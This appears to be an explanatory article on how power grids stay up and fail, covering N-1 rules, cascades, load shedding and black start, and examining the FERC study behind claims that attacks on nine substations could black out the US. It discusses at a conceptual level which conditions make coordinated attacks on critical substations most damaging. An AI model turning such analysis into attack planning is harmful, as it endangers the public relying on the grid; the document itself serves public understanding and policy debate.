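# How fragile electrical grids are to coordinated, low-cost autonomous attacks

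## How a power grid stays up and how it fails

An electrical grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and local wires that carries electricity from generators to the people who use it. Parts of it fail every day without most customers noticing. Since 2014, a claim has spread widely that attacks on a handful of sites could black out the whole United States for months, and cheap drones and artificial intelligence have made it seem more plausible. Judging the claim requires some physics and an understanding of the rules engineers use to keep one failure from causing others.

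### The parts of a grid

North American power stations generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts to send it long distances, because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much power. Near a city, more transformers lower the voltage in stages to the 120 and 240 volts that most American homes use. These voltages come from the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up after the blackout hit an area of about 50 million people.

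A substation is a site where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage. It also has circuit breakers, which are switches that disconnect a line or machine when something goes wrong. The large power transformers that serve the high-voltage grid are usually custom-built, and they are slow to replace. The bulk power system consists of the generators and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions, and excludes the local distribution wires that run down streets.

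Three grids cover the contiguous United States. The Eastern Interconnection covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the country and much of Canada, the Western Interconnection covers the western third and two Canadian provinces, and most of Texas has an interconnection of its own. Within each one, all the generators turn in step at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). Only a few small direct-current links join the three. The two ends of such a link need not be in step, so a collapse on one side does not pull the other out of step. The 2003 blackout hit about a tenth of the Eastern Interconnection's demand and did not affect the other two.

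When a town in a large interconnection loses its own power station, it draws on hundreds of others at once. The same connections also spread a disturbance in one place to everyone on the network, though usually in a much weakened form.

### Why supply and demand must match

A grid stores almost none of the electricity it carries, so generators must supply what customers use plus what is lost at every instant. Battery storage has grown considerably since the Task Force wrote that bulk storage was uneconomic, but batteries act as sources or loads on the grid, and supply and demand must still balance.

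Frequency shows whether supply and demand are balanced. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators. The generators slow down, and the frequency falls below 60 hertz (50 in Europe). When supply exceeds demand, the generators speed up. Small deviations are normal, and automatic controls constantly correct them. Large ones cause vibrations that can break turbine blades.

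Voltage is a more local matter. Motors, transformers and the lines themselves need reactive power, which does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields that alternating-current equipment depends on. Generators and some other devices supply it, but it does not travel far on heavily loaded lines, so an area that runs short cannot easily import more. The area's voltage then falls, and below a certain point it collapses. Too much voltage is also dangerous because current can arc across insulation. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with fast-rising voltage, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, which called it the first of its kind. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

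Operators cannot send power down a chosen route. Alternating current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to the impedance (roughly, the electrical resistance) of each. Operators relieve an overloaded line mainly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. When a line drops out, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, before operators can respond.

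### The N-1 criterion

Because parts will fail, operators run the grid as though the worst single failure were about to happen. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), defines a contingency as the sudden loss of a generator, line, circuit breaker or similar part. NERC writes the continent's reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US bulk power system, approves them. Compliance was voluntary until after the 2003 blackout.

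The N-1 criterion requires a system of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them, which means that no remaining line overheats, voltages stay within limits and the generators stay in step. After a loss, operators work out which failure would now be the worst and adjust the system until it could survive that one too. NERC's policy at the time of the Task Force allowed at most 30 minutes for this. In a few cases, such as dense cities or lines that share a tower, operators prepare for two losses at once, or N-2.

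Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires grid operators to simulate a list of contingencies at least once every 15 minutes and prepare a remedy for any that would breach operating limits.

Customers can lose power even when a grid meets N-1, so the details of the rule matter for any argument about attacks. North American companies plan their grids under NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, in force since July 2023. Each year planners simulate a range of failures, and the result they must achieve depends on how severe the failure is.

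| Failure that planners simulate | Deliberate cuts to customers | Cascading or uncontrolled break-up |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer | Not allowed, as a rule | Not allowed |
| One line or transformer, then time for operators to adjust, then another | Allowed | Not allowed |
| "Extreme events", such as two losses with no time to adjust, or the loss of a whole substation | No limit | Planners must study the event and evaluate ways to reduce the risk or the harm |

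Even in the mildest case, customers may lose power if their only supply ran through the part that failed. A coordinated attack on several sites would belong in the bottom row, where this standard requires companies to assess the consequences but not to build a grid that would survive. A separate security standard, CIP-014, covers protecting the substations whose loss could set off a widespread collapse.

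European Commission rules draw the boundary differently, with operators sorting contingencies into ordinary, exceptional and out-of-range, partly by probability. An exceptional contingency involves several simultaneous losses with a common cause. Operators must include it on their list if its impact would be high, or if the weather or operating conditions have made it much more likely. A simultaneous attack fits this definition well enough, but an operator that judged it too improbable could class it as out-of-range and leave it off the list. The rules also excuse operators from N-1 while they are preparing a remedy and, unless a member state decides otherwise, where the consequences would stay local.

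The list of failures that planners prepare for changes with experience. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes a new planning standard for extreme heat and cold, which FERC ordered in 2023 because the existing one left a gap. Events can also go beyond what the list covers. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), wrote that the circumstances behind the 2025 blackout "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The company had an interest in that explanation, since it was answering for its own operation of the system, but the logic is sound. A grid that meets N-1 can still fail half an hour later if enough goes wrong together.

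Finally, N-1 does not account for how long repairs take. A line that trips in a thunderstorm may be back in seconds, while a wrecked transformer may be out for a year, but each counts as one contingency. NERC's planning standard partly addresses this by requiring planners to rerun their studies without any equipment that takes a year or more to obtain, if the company's stock of spares could leave it without that equipment.

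### A city with three lines

For example, a city might need 180 megawatts (MW) and have no power station of its own. Three identical lines supply it, and each can carry 100 MW. Normally, each line carries 60 MW.

If one of the three lines fails, the other two immediately carry 90 MW each, which is within their 100 MW limit, and the city keeps all its power. The system has met the N-1 criterion, but it can't meet it again in this state. If a second line fails, the last one has to carry all 180 MW, so automatic protection disconnects it and the city loses power. Operators can prevent this by cutting 80 MW of demand before the second failure. The last line then has to carry only 100 MW, and more than half the city keeps its power.

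This is why the time between the two failures matters so much. Given half an hour, operators might restore the first line or start a generator inside the city, if it had one. With 80 MW generated locally, the two remaining lines would carry 50 MW each, and either could carry the full 100 MW if the other failed. If the failures come seconds apart, operators have no time to do this, and only an automatic scheme that immediately disconnects 80 MW of demand would keep the rest supplied.

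In general, *n* identical lines of capacity *C* can lose *k* lines and still serve a demand *L* only if *L* is no greater than (*n* − *k*) × *C*. For this city's three 100 MW lines, the N-1 limit is 200 MW and the N-2 limit is 100 MW. If demand grew to 210 MW, each line would carry only 70 MW, but the city would fail N-1 because losing one line would put 105 MW on each of the other two. The unused capacity on a line running at 60 or 70 per cent of its limit is needed as a safety margin in case another line fails.

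Real lines differ in impedance, so they share power unequally. If one of the three had half the impedance of the others, it would carry 90 MW and the others 45 MW each. If one of the higher-impedance lines then failed, the power would split 120 to 60, and the low-impedance line would overload even though the two remaining lines have a combined capacity of 200 MW. Planners therefore have to simulate the network and cannot just add up its capacity.

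### How one failure leads to the next

A cascading failure is a chain in which each loss overloads or destabilises other parts of the grid until they drop out too. The city's blackout is not yet a cascade, because nothing outside the city has failed. But suppose the city is also connected through a neighbouring town, whose lines can carry another 50 MW. When the city's last direct line trips, its 180 MW of demand shifts to the town's lines, which overload and trip too. The town then loses power, and any power that had been flowing through it must take other routes.

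The Task Force described how such a chain starts slowly and then speeds up. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree and short-circuit. A protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage, detects the fault and opens the circuit breakers, usually within a tenth of a second. Power shifts to other lines, the system settles, and operators have some minutes to act. The remaining lines carry more each time another line is lost, and heavily loaded lines consume more reactive power, so voltages across the area begin to fall.

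After that, lines can disconnect without a fault. A relay detects a short circuit by its high current and low voltage. A sound line in a badly strained grid can produce the same readings, so common relays disconnect it too, which strains the next line. Power surges back and forth between regions as generators speed up and slow down, and some generators fall out of step with the rest. Generators' own protection systems then begin to disconnect them. By this stage no human intervention can stop the process. In 2003 it was over about seven minutes after the line trip that set it off.

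Most of the equipment that drops out in a cascade is undamaged. According to *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026), a modelling study of power grids, a second component that fails after a first is typically shut down by protection that acts when an operating limit is passed, not by physical damage. The Task Force saw avoiding damage as the purpose of this design, because a power station that disconnects in time is in good condition to help rebuild the system afterwards. Protecting the equipment this way means that customers lose power.

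Cascades end for physical reasons. Voltage and current swings weaken with distance until they are too small to trip anything. Dense networks of very high-voltage lines absorb more of a surge than long single lines do. Once enough connections have opened, the disturbance has no path left to follow. It is difficult to predict where a cascade will end because a contingency may set off automatic actions that change the course of events. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Abnormal Operations* (2025), teaching material from an association of grid engineers, describes cascading contingencies as hard to model.

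### Load shedding, islanding and black start

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system. Operators can order it by hand, as in the three-line city. Automatic systems do it when an emergency moves too fast for people to respond. One kind responds to low voltage and is meant to keep a local shortage of reactive power from spreading. The other responds to low frequency and matters most when a grid has broken apart.

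Such a break-up is islanding: the grid splits into separate parts, each with whatever generators and customers happen to be inside it, and some parts may keep running. An island lives or dies by its own balance. Suppose that one has 1,000 MW of demand and generators that can give only 800 MW, all of them at full output. A standard formula tells how fast its frequency drops:

rate of fall = *f* × Δ*P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

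Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the shortfall, *S* the capacity of the generators, and *H* the number of seconds that the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. With a typical *H* of four seconds, the frequency falls at nearly 1.9 hertz per second. In the schemes that the Task Force described, the first cuts generally came at 59.3 hertz, which this island would reach in less than half a second. Generators disconnected to avoid damage at about 57.5 hertz, which it would reach in about 1.3 seconds, leaving about a second after the first cuts to stop the fall.

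Cutting 200 MW, a fifth of the demand, restores the balance. NERC required schemes able to shed at least 25 to 30 per cent of load in steps, so this island has a good chance. An island with the same demand but only 600 MW of generation would have to shed 40 per cent and might well go dark. Automatic shedding can also fail in an island of the right size if some generators disconnect too early or the voltage is already collapsing. It does not correct high voltage either. It operated in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. The report also notes that lightly loaded lines push voltage up, which suggests why cutting demand was the wrong response.

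If an island fails, operators have to restart it, but most large power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Operators therefore begin with the few generators that don't, often hydroelectric plants or small turbines, in a process called a black start. They use one of these generators to energise a line and start a bigger station, then reconnect customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand equal at every step. They build up several small islands this way, then synchronise and join them. A live neighbouring grid makes the job easier. In 2025, after some failed attempts, Spain had eight black-start islands running within about three hours, according to Power Peak Digest, and it also drew on its links to the rest of Europe. Portugal had its supply back after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16 (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power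 outage*).

### Three different outcomes

Public claims about grid attacks often conflate three outcomes that differ in cause, size and, most of all, duration.

A local outage is the loss of supply to a street, a town or part of a city while the surrounding grid keeps running. It can happen when a car hits a pole, a builder cuts a cable or lightning strikes a line, and the reliability rules for the bulk power system were never meant to prevent all such outages. The loss of a substation can cause a larger one. How long an outage lasts depends on whether crews can supply customers by another route. In the strict sense, service restoration means bringing power back this way, before the damaged equipment is replaced.

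A cascade produces a regional collapse, which may cut power to millions of people within minutes. If protection has worked, the lines, transformers and generators are intact and operators have to bring them back into service. European law puts a grid operator's system in the "blackout state" when it has lost more than half of its demand, or all voltage for at least three minutes, whether or not equipment is broken. Protection can fail, and extreme conditions can melt conductors or wreck turbines, so a collapse may leave some damage.

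Lasting physical damage is the destruction of equipment that takes months or years to replace. On its own, it may cut power to very few homes. If a company loses one large transformer and the grid was secure to N-1, power flows through the others and customers may never notice. But until a replacement arrives, the system has less margin for the next failure.

Customer-hours, the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they went without, can hide the difference between a large, short outage and a small, long one. An outage that affects 10 million customers for 12 hours and one that affects 50,000 customers for 100 days both total 120 million customer-hours. Responding to the first takes control rooms and black-start plans, while the second takes spare parts, repair crews and temporary supplies.

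A blackout could be both national and months long only if all three interconnections, which are only weakly linked, collapsed and the destroyed equipment was so essential that operators could not restore most customers by routing power around it.

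## The view that a few attacks could black out a country

The claim that a few attacks could black out the United States rests mainly on work that FERC's staff did in early 2013. The work became public a year later through Smith's (2014) *Wall Street Journal* article, *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*. Smith reported that losing nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a very hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout that might last weeks, if not months. FERC declined to discuss the work, so Smith relied on people familiar with it and on an internal memo.

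### The case for the claim

The claim has a plausible basis in the reliability rules, which do not require a grid to survive the sudden loss of a whole substation, let alone several. Smith wrote that a small number of substations are disproportionately important for keeping power flowing across large regions. Losing several of them at once could start cascading failures before operators had time to adjust.

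FERC's staff used software to calculate how the three interconnections would perform without various combinations of substations from a list of 30. According to Smith's sources, the systems could go dark after the loss of four sites in the East, three in the West and two in Texas. Different sets of nine gave similar results, which strengthens the case because it suggests that the weakness lies in how the whole network is built, and that guarding a single site might not remove the danger. Smith also cited experts who said that other simulations widely used in the industry had produced similar results.

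In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical matters, found that losing two or three transmission substations at nearly the same time would usually cause a serious blackout of a region or utility. It expected the blackout to be short where local supply roughly matched demand. It concluded that losing more than three would cause long blackouts in many areas of the country. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service report to Congress, quoted this finding when it set out the debate.

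The most substantial published support for this view is the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). The Council was the operating arm of the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science. Its committee finished the report in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for it, classified all of it and didn't clear it for release until 2012. The warning came partly from people who had run power systems, including a retired head of NERC's predecessor and a retired president of Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility.

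A National Academies committee concluded that terrorists could black out large regions for weeks or months and do much more damage to the system than a storm like Hurricane Sandy, according to *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), the release that accompanied its report. Many key facilities had no guards. Competition in wholesale power since the 1990s had also led companies to use the transmission network in ways its designers had not intended, leaving many high-voltage lines heavily stressed and more exposed to multiple failures after an attack. The committee's chair, the engineer M. Granger Morgan, said damage of hundreds of billions of dollars was "no stretch of the imagination".

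The argument that such a blackout would last a long time depends on large transformers. Operators can restart an undamaged grid within hours or days, but they would have to replace a destroyed transformer. The committee noted that large transformers are often custom-built, that most came from abroad, and that delivery could take months to years. Smith added that the three interconnections have few links between them and that sending power from one to another would be hard.

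Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC until November 2013 and became the claim's main advocate, saw all this as a reason to spend money on a few sites. He told Smith by email that probably fewer than 100 high-voltage substations needed protection from physical attack, and that protecting them would not be a monumental task or inordinately expensive. The utility Dominion Resources was already planning to spend $300 million to $500 million within seven years to harden its facilities.

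The older studies, however, describe blackouts in only part of the country. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that they could affect many areas, and the National Research Council's committee wrote that they could affect large regions. The committee also observed that international terrorists had so far shown limited interest in attacking the US grid, though it warned against complacency. The idea that a few attacks could black out all three interconnections at once comes from FERC's work.

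### What FERC's staff produced

After the article appeared, Lisa Murkowski, the senior Republican on the Senate energy committee, sent FERC more than 40 written questions. The *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* describes the study as two PowerPoint presentations that Wellinghoff had ordered. Engineers from two FERC offices did the work with an outside consultant who had decades of industry experience. They chose their method and software in February and early March 2013 and considered no alternative approach.

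They presented the first set of slides to Wellinghoff on 20 March, in a meeting of about half an hour meant to identify critical points in each interconnection. He asked follow-up questions, which the team answered in a second presentation on 12 April. His requests included scenarios that would make the national grid collapse, according to *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Energy (DOE). FERC is an independent part of the DOE.

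The engineers were asked to look for combinations that end in collapse, so their result can show that such combinations exist in their model. It doesn't estimate how likely a collapse would be after a real attack, in which some substations might survive and demand might be lower.

FERC told Murkowski that Wellinghoff had never stated his purpose for the analysis, but he told the inspector general's staff that he had wanted to check the National Research Council's report and a 1981 report by Congress's auditors on federal preparedness for electrical emergencies. He thought the analysis validated both because it showed that attacks on a small number of places could significantly affect the grid, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headlines.

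FERC replied to the senator separately about the method, software, inputs and assumptions because the information was technical. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2015 that neither FERC nor any other agency had released the details of the method or the results. FERC treated the slides as "critical energy infrastructure information", a category for details that could help someone plan an attack, and people outside the agency generally had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see them. The DOE Office of Inspector General received copies of 106 signed agreements, 103 of them from industry.

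Wellinghoff presented the findings to utility chief executives on 10 June 2013 at a meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities. He also briefed the Secretary of Energy, and FERC staff discussed the results with the White House National Security Council and congressional staff. Senior officials and executives therefore knew the conclusions months before the press did, but outside researchers could not repeat the calculation.

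### The email behind the 18 months

The best-known version of the claim is that the country would be without power for 18 months. Smith took it from the internal memo, in which Leonard Tao, FERC's director of external affairs, wrote that the whole US grid would be "down for at least 18 months, probably longer" if attackers destroyed nine interconnection substations and also a transformer manufacturer.

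According to FERC's *First Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Tao's memo was a 25 June 2013 email meant to help Wellinghoff focus his message before a meeting with national security staff at the White House. Tao had not seen the study. He relied on conversations with Wellinghoff and his own understanding of the chairman's broader message about the April 2013 rifle attack on California's Metcalf substation. He first saw the slides in March 2014, when senators asked for copies.

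Murkowski asked why the email's substance and tone were "significantly more dramatic than the actual FERC Study". FERC did not dispute the comparison and answered that the tone reflected Wellinghoff's views at the time. Tao, a lawyer, had told Smith in an approved statement that he had no expertise in grid engineering and that her quotation "simply parrots back specific points that then-Chairman Wellinghoff wanted to make".

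FERC had a reason to distance itself from the email, because by then its new acting chairman, Cheryl LaFleur, was dealing with the leak and had publicly criticised the publication of sensitive material about the grid. *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (Physics Today, 2014) quotes her telling senators that publishing such material "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility". But the email was not purely a press officer's invention. Nine of the 13 people who received it before February 2014 had reviewed the study, including the heads of the two offices that produced it, and Smith wrote that some people at the agency did believe an attack could cause an extraordinarily long blackout.

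Still, the sentence was a talking point by someone who had not read the analysis, and no published calculation supports the figure of 18 months. The figure is understandable because transformers take a long time to deliver, but a delivery time is how long one machine will be missing. A blackout would last that long only if operators could not reconnect most customers by other routes in the meantime.

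### The Energy Department's change of mind

Energy Department officials first treated the slides as a national secret, then found that the scenarios in them did not justify classification. On 9 April 2014, the department's Office of Inspector General warned FERC in *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* that the department's experts believed at least one presentation should have been classified when it was created. The office urged FERC to secure every copy. This urgent alert relied on preliminary evidence about how the document was handled and did not assess whether nine attacks would black out the country.

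FERC asked for a formal decision in July. On 11 August 2014 the department ruled the material unclassified, and both experts behind the April alert agreed after receiving more information from FERC's staff. The Department of Homeland Security said that if it had produced such material, it would have treated it as sensitive but unclassified.

In explaining the ruling, the department's officials wrote that the study's assumptions included that the targeted generating stations were at peak capability, that every safety system designed to prevent the stated consequences had failed, and that each substation was completely lost and could not be brought back into service. They called these assumptions "highly unlikely". Even under them, they wrote, the result would be interconnections split into islands of power for an unspecified length of time, "not total loss of power".

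Some federal officials had already told Smith that the analysis might overstate the grid's vulnerability. In January 2015 the inspector general's office gave specific reasons to doubt its conclusions. The office found that FERC's staff, intentionally or not, had discredited their own results and left the analysis "of questionable value". Later that year, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the investigation "appears to discredit" FERC's analysis.

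The ruling deserves more weight than press accounts of the study because the officials who made it had seen the material. But it isn't a full technical review, since they only had to decide whether disclosure could damage national security, not how well the grid would withstand an attack. They relied partly on FERC's staff, who in 2013 had given presentations that some of them described as showing potentially devastating effects, and who in 2014 called the scenarios "hypothetical". Officials at all three agencies also had a practical reason to prefer an unclassified ruling, because they believed classification would stop them from sharing the findings with utilities and so hinder efforts to fix the problem.

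Some of the assumptions are more plausible than others. Hot days with very high demand come every summer. The simultaneous failure of all the relevant safety systems is much less plausible, because engineers install several kinds of protection so that one can act when another does not. Assuming that nobody can restore any part of a wrecked substation is reasonable for the first hours but much less so for the following months.

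### What an unpublished model can support

Smith described FERC's work as a power-flow analysis. This kind of analysis calculates the voltage at each point and the power on every line from the network's layout, each generator's output and the demand in each place. To represent an attack, an engineer removes some components and runs the calculation again. In its basic form, the calculation describes a steady state at one moment, so it leaves out the seconds in which relays trip and generators fall out of step, as well as repair crews and spare parts.

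FERC's staff may have also used other methods, but the public material suggests they did not calculate how long a blackout would last. The department's officials, who had the material, wrote of islands lasting an unspecified time. The "weeks, if not months" in Smith's article therefore probably came from a separate judgement about how long replacement equipment would take to arrive.

The example of the city with three 100 MW lines shows why unstated assumptions matter. If two lines fail together when the city needs 180 MW, it goes dark unless an automatic scheme immediately cuts enough demand. If the same two lines fail on a mild day, when the city needs only 90 MW, the remaining line can carry it all and no one loses power.

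A study that reported only that losing two lines "could black out the city" would be correct, but readers couldn't tell what result to expect without knowing the level of demand and whether the engineers had allowed for load shedding. FERC's slides leave the public with much the same uncertainty about the three interconnections.

For the same reason, nine is not a fixed threshold. Smith reported that the systems could go dark if attackers disabled "as few as" nine sites, and experts told her that the number would vary with available generation, demand and other factors. Nine is also the sum of separate estimates for the East, the West and Texas, and all three would have to be right on the same day for a nationwide blackout. If the estimate for one interconnection were too pessimistic, the other two might still collapse, but a large part of the country would keep its power and could send crews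 and equipment.

The two sides disagree most sharply about how complete the blackout would be. Smith's sources spoke of the entire network collapsing, while the department's officials described islands in which some power remained. Wellinghoff's account was closer to the officials'. He told the inspector general's staff that his presentation showed that "sections of the grid would black out" if attackers destroyed a number of pieces of equipment. Even a partial blackout would be a disaster, because operators might have to ration supply on some islands for a long time.

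Under severe assumptions, experienced engineers using standard industry tools found several combinations of substations whose loss at peak demand would break up the interconnections. This fits what the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Research Council's committee had concluded about regions. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service judged that most analysts accepted that severe regional, "if not national", outages may be technically possible under certain conditions. The slides do not establish how likely such an outcome is, how many people would lose power or for how long. Because the model is unpublished, the department's criticisms are as hard to check as the results, so the model cannot be good evidence against the claim either.

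### Later uses of the number nine

Other outlets began to drop the conditions within a day of the *Journal*'s story. On 13 March 2014 NPR reported that saboteurs could black out the entire grid for months by disabling as few as nine substations, and that such attacks would be especially damaging on a hot summer day. NPR thus presented the hot day as something that would make a blackout worse, although in Smith's article it was part of the scenario that produced the blackout. Utility Dive, a trade publication, noted that some people thought the study overstated the danger but concluded that it "clearly shows how the grid may be more vulnerable than generally thought".

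Other writers applied the number nine to transformers instead of substations. In a paper on cyberattacks, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, mentioned a scenario in which disrupting "just nine transformers" could cause widespread outages. A substation may contain many transformers, so losing nine transformers is much less damage than losing nine substations. The gunmen at the Metcalf substation disabled 17 transformers, and operators avoided a blackout by rerouting power.

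People have gradually come to treat the 18 months as a finding of the study. After a 2022 attack on substations in Moore County, North Carolina, an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, attributed both the nine substations and outages of up to 18 months to the same federal report. The article turned Tao's "at least" 18 months into a maximum and left out the transformer manufacturer.

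The claim returned to the news in August 2026 through a *New York Times Magazine* article, which Nesi (2026) summarised for the *New York Post* in *Shockingly vulnerable US power grid could result in 18-month nationwide blackout*. Wellinghoff again said there that losing nine substations across the three grids could black out the country. He added that it did not matter which nine, as long as each was among the ten most important in its region, which is a stronger claim than Smith's report that different sets gave similar results. Nesi also wrote that FERC carried out its analysis soon after the Metcalf attack, but the team had given its second presentation four days before the attack.

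Two weeks later, the newsletter *An 18-Month Blackout and Other Horrors* (Shonkwiler, 2026) described the 18-month blackout as a warning that FERC itself had issued in 2013, although the claim came from a line in an internal email. Shonkwiler had not read the magazine article and was responding to the discussion around it.

As the wording of the claim changed, so did the weapon. Smith's article was about saboteurs like the gunmen at Metcalf, the Council on Foreign Relations applied the number to hackers, and Nesi wrote of a possible "precision weapon strike". The claim extends easily to cheap drones because FERC's staff modelled the loss of substations, not how they were destroyed. The Edison Electric Institute, whose members heard Wellinghoff's briefing in 2013, told Utility Dive in 2026 that physical threats to the grid are not new but that drones "do present unique challenges". It said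 utilities' defences include limiting single points of failure, which would reduce the concentration of power flows that the claim depends on.

Drones could make it cheaper to attempt several attacks at once, and so make the scenario more likely, but they do not change its consequences. FERC's staff assumed that all nine substations were completely lost and that operators could not restore any of them. A drone that damages part of a substation does not meet those conditions.

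## The views that grids resist collapse, or that repeated damage is the real danger

Two other views rest on the same physics as the nine-substation claim but reach different conclusions. Grid operators and reliability bodies tend to hold the resilience view, that a collapse is hard to cause and usually short. The exhaustion view comes mostly from people who have followed Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system. They think it is misleading to look for one decisive blow, because a long campaign can destroy equipment faster than crews can repair it and leave regions short of power for months.

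### Why operators expect a grid to hold

The Reuters columnist John Kemp took the resilience side early, in a 2014 column headlined "Snipers Won't Blackout US Power Grid, But Sun May". The headline presumably refers to solar storms, which can drive unwanted currents through long power lines across a whole region at once, whereas gunmen can damage only the sites they reach. In the same debate, The Week's *Maybe America's energy grid is safer than we thought* responded to Jon Wellinghoff's warning that the Metcalf gunmen might have been rehearsing for synchronised attacks around the country.

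On this view, an attack can cause a widespread collapse only if other lines lack the spare capacity to carry the rerouted power, load shedding fails, and the disturbance spreads far before it weakens. Even then, the other two interconnections would stay up, and operators could soon restart undamaged equipment. CIP-014 requires owners to identify and protect the few sites whose loss might overcome all these defences.

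These layers protect the grid less if their failures are linked. Suppose that rerouting, load shedding and the damping effect of distance would each fail in one attack out of ten. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in one attack out of 1,000. But a heatwave that leaves lines with no room for rerouted power also strains generators and lowers voltages. If a rerouting failure raised the chance of each later failure to one in two, all three would fail in one attack out of 40. The Energy Department officials who reviewed the FERC study in 2014 called it highly unlikely that every safety system would fail, and much of the dispute is about how unlikely that is.

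Michael Ball is chief executive of the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the NERC division that collects and shares warnings about threats to the grid. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that no cyberattack had yet caused a loss of load in North America. He also said that the centre knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid, cyber or physical. The mandatory standards he listed include physical protection for critical substations and control centres.

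At the same hearing, Sharla Artz, a vice president of Xcel Energy, a utility with 3.9 million electricity customers, spoke for her company and the Edison Electric Institute. *Testimony of Sharla B. Artz* (Artz, 2025) describes layers of security designed to eliminate single points of failure. Companies that break the mandatory security standards can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day. When a storm or an attack cuts power, utilities send each other repair crews. Every two years, thousands of people across the United States and Canada take part in GridEx, an exercise that ends with executives and officials working through a hypothetical coordinated attack by a foreign state.

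These witnesses described plans and duties but did not measure how the grid would perform. The clean record Ball described covers only cyberattacks, and physical attacks have a different history. Industry spending is also an imprecise guide to how well the grid would survive an attack. Aaronson (2026), the Edison Electric Institute's head of security, told Congress that the institute's members had invested more than $200 billion in 2025. That sum covers everything that makes the grid stronger, smarter or more flexible, and he gave no separate figure for surviving an attack.

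Weather gives the resilience view better support. *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021), a National Academies report, identifies it as historically the leading cause of large disruptions in the country. Storms often break many things at once across a wide area, so crews get regular practice at repairing them. But the outages are not always short. After hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the National Research Council committee wrote, it took several months to restore certain portions of the system. Widespread physical damage can take this long to repair even when no one is attacking the repair crews.

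The Council on Foreign Relations judged that disrupting grid operations with a cyberattack would be "extremely difficult but not impossible". It reasoned that an attacker would need months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise, so the main threat came from hostile states. During Joe Biden's presidency, his energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, said that enemies of the United States were capable of shutting down its grid. Cybersecurity Dive reported that security experts nonetheless saw little imminent risk of a widespread blackout, and it cited the high redundancy of the bulk power system. Both could be right, since Granholm was talking about what attackers could do and the experts about what was likely soon. The need for a team with broad expertise is the weakest part of the Council's reasoning, since AI can now do some of that work. Artz said the use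 of AI in cyberattacks was one reason utilities were seeing more threats.

### A record without a large attack

The resilience view relies on a peacetime record with no large coordinated attack on the US grid. That could mean that the grid would withstand one, or only that nobody has seriously tried. Storms and accidents don't show whether it would withstand such an attack either, because their damage isn't aimed at the places where it would do the most harm.

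A quiet record is weaker evidence than it seems, even about how often people try. If the chance of a large attack were 11 per cent every year, a country would still have about a one in 20 chance of going 25 years without one. After *n* years without an event, it is hard to rule out a yearly chance as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, and cheap drones are a reason to think it has not. Utility Dive reported in 2026 that many utilities were still exploring how to fit drone detection into their security plans.

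After the Metcalf attack, M. Granger Morgan, who chaired the National Research Council's committee, told the Los Angeles Times, "We've got a vulnerability and we've got to get serious about fixing it" (*Attack on electric grid raises alarm*, 2014). His committee had also warned against assuming that more construction would solve the problem. New power stations and lines can cause congestion elsewhere on the network and make it less reliable unless companies plan them carefully.

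Some utilities have drawn similar conclusions from experience. After an attack on Berlin's electricity supply in January 2026, the association of German municipal utilities (VKU) called for a national reserve to deal with blackouts. *Nationale Reserve Blackout & Krisenintervention* (2026) describes cases where a shock overrides the N-1 principle and cuts off a town or region, and calls for power to be restored within 24 hours of activating the reserve. The proposal assumes that attackers can defeat N-1 locally and aims to shorten the outage. It does not support the idea of a national collapse.

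Ball also warned the subcommittee that hostile states "possess the capability to disrupt critical infrastructure in North America", and that mandatory standards were not enough on their own. He and Artz were both asking Congress to support threat-sharing programmes, so they had reason to stress the danger as well as the industry's readiness. The resilience view is therefore best read as a judgement about what usually happens when parts of a grid fail. It is a much less reliable forecast of what would happen if capable people attacked several important sites at once.

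### Damage that outpaces repair

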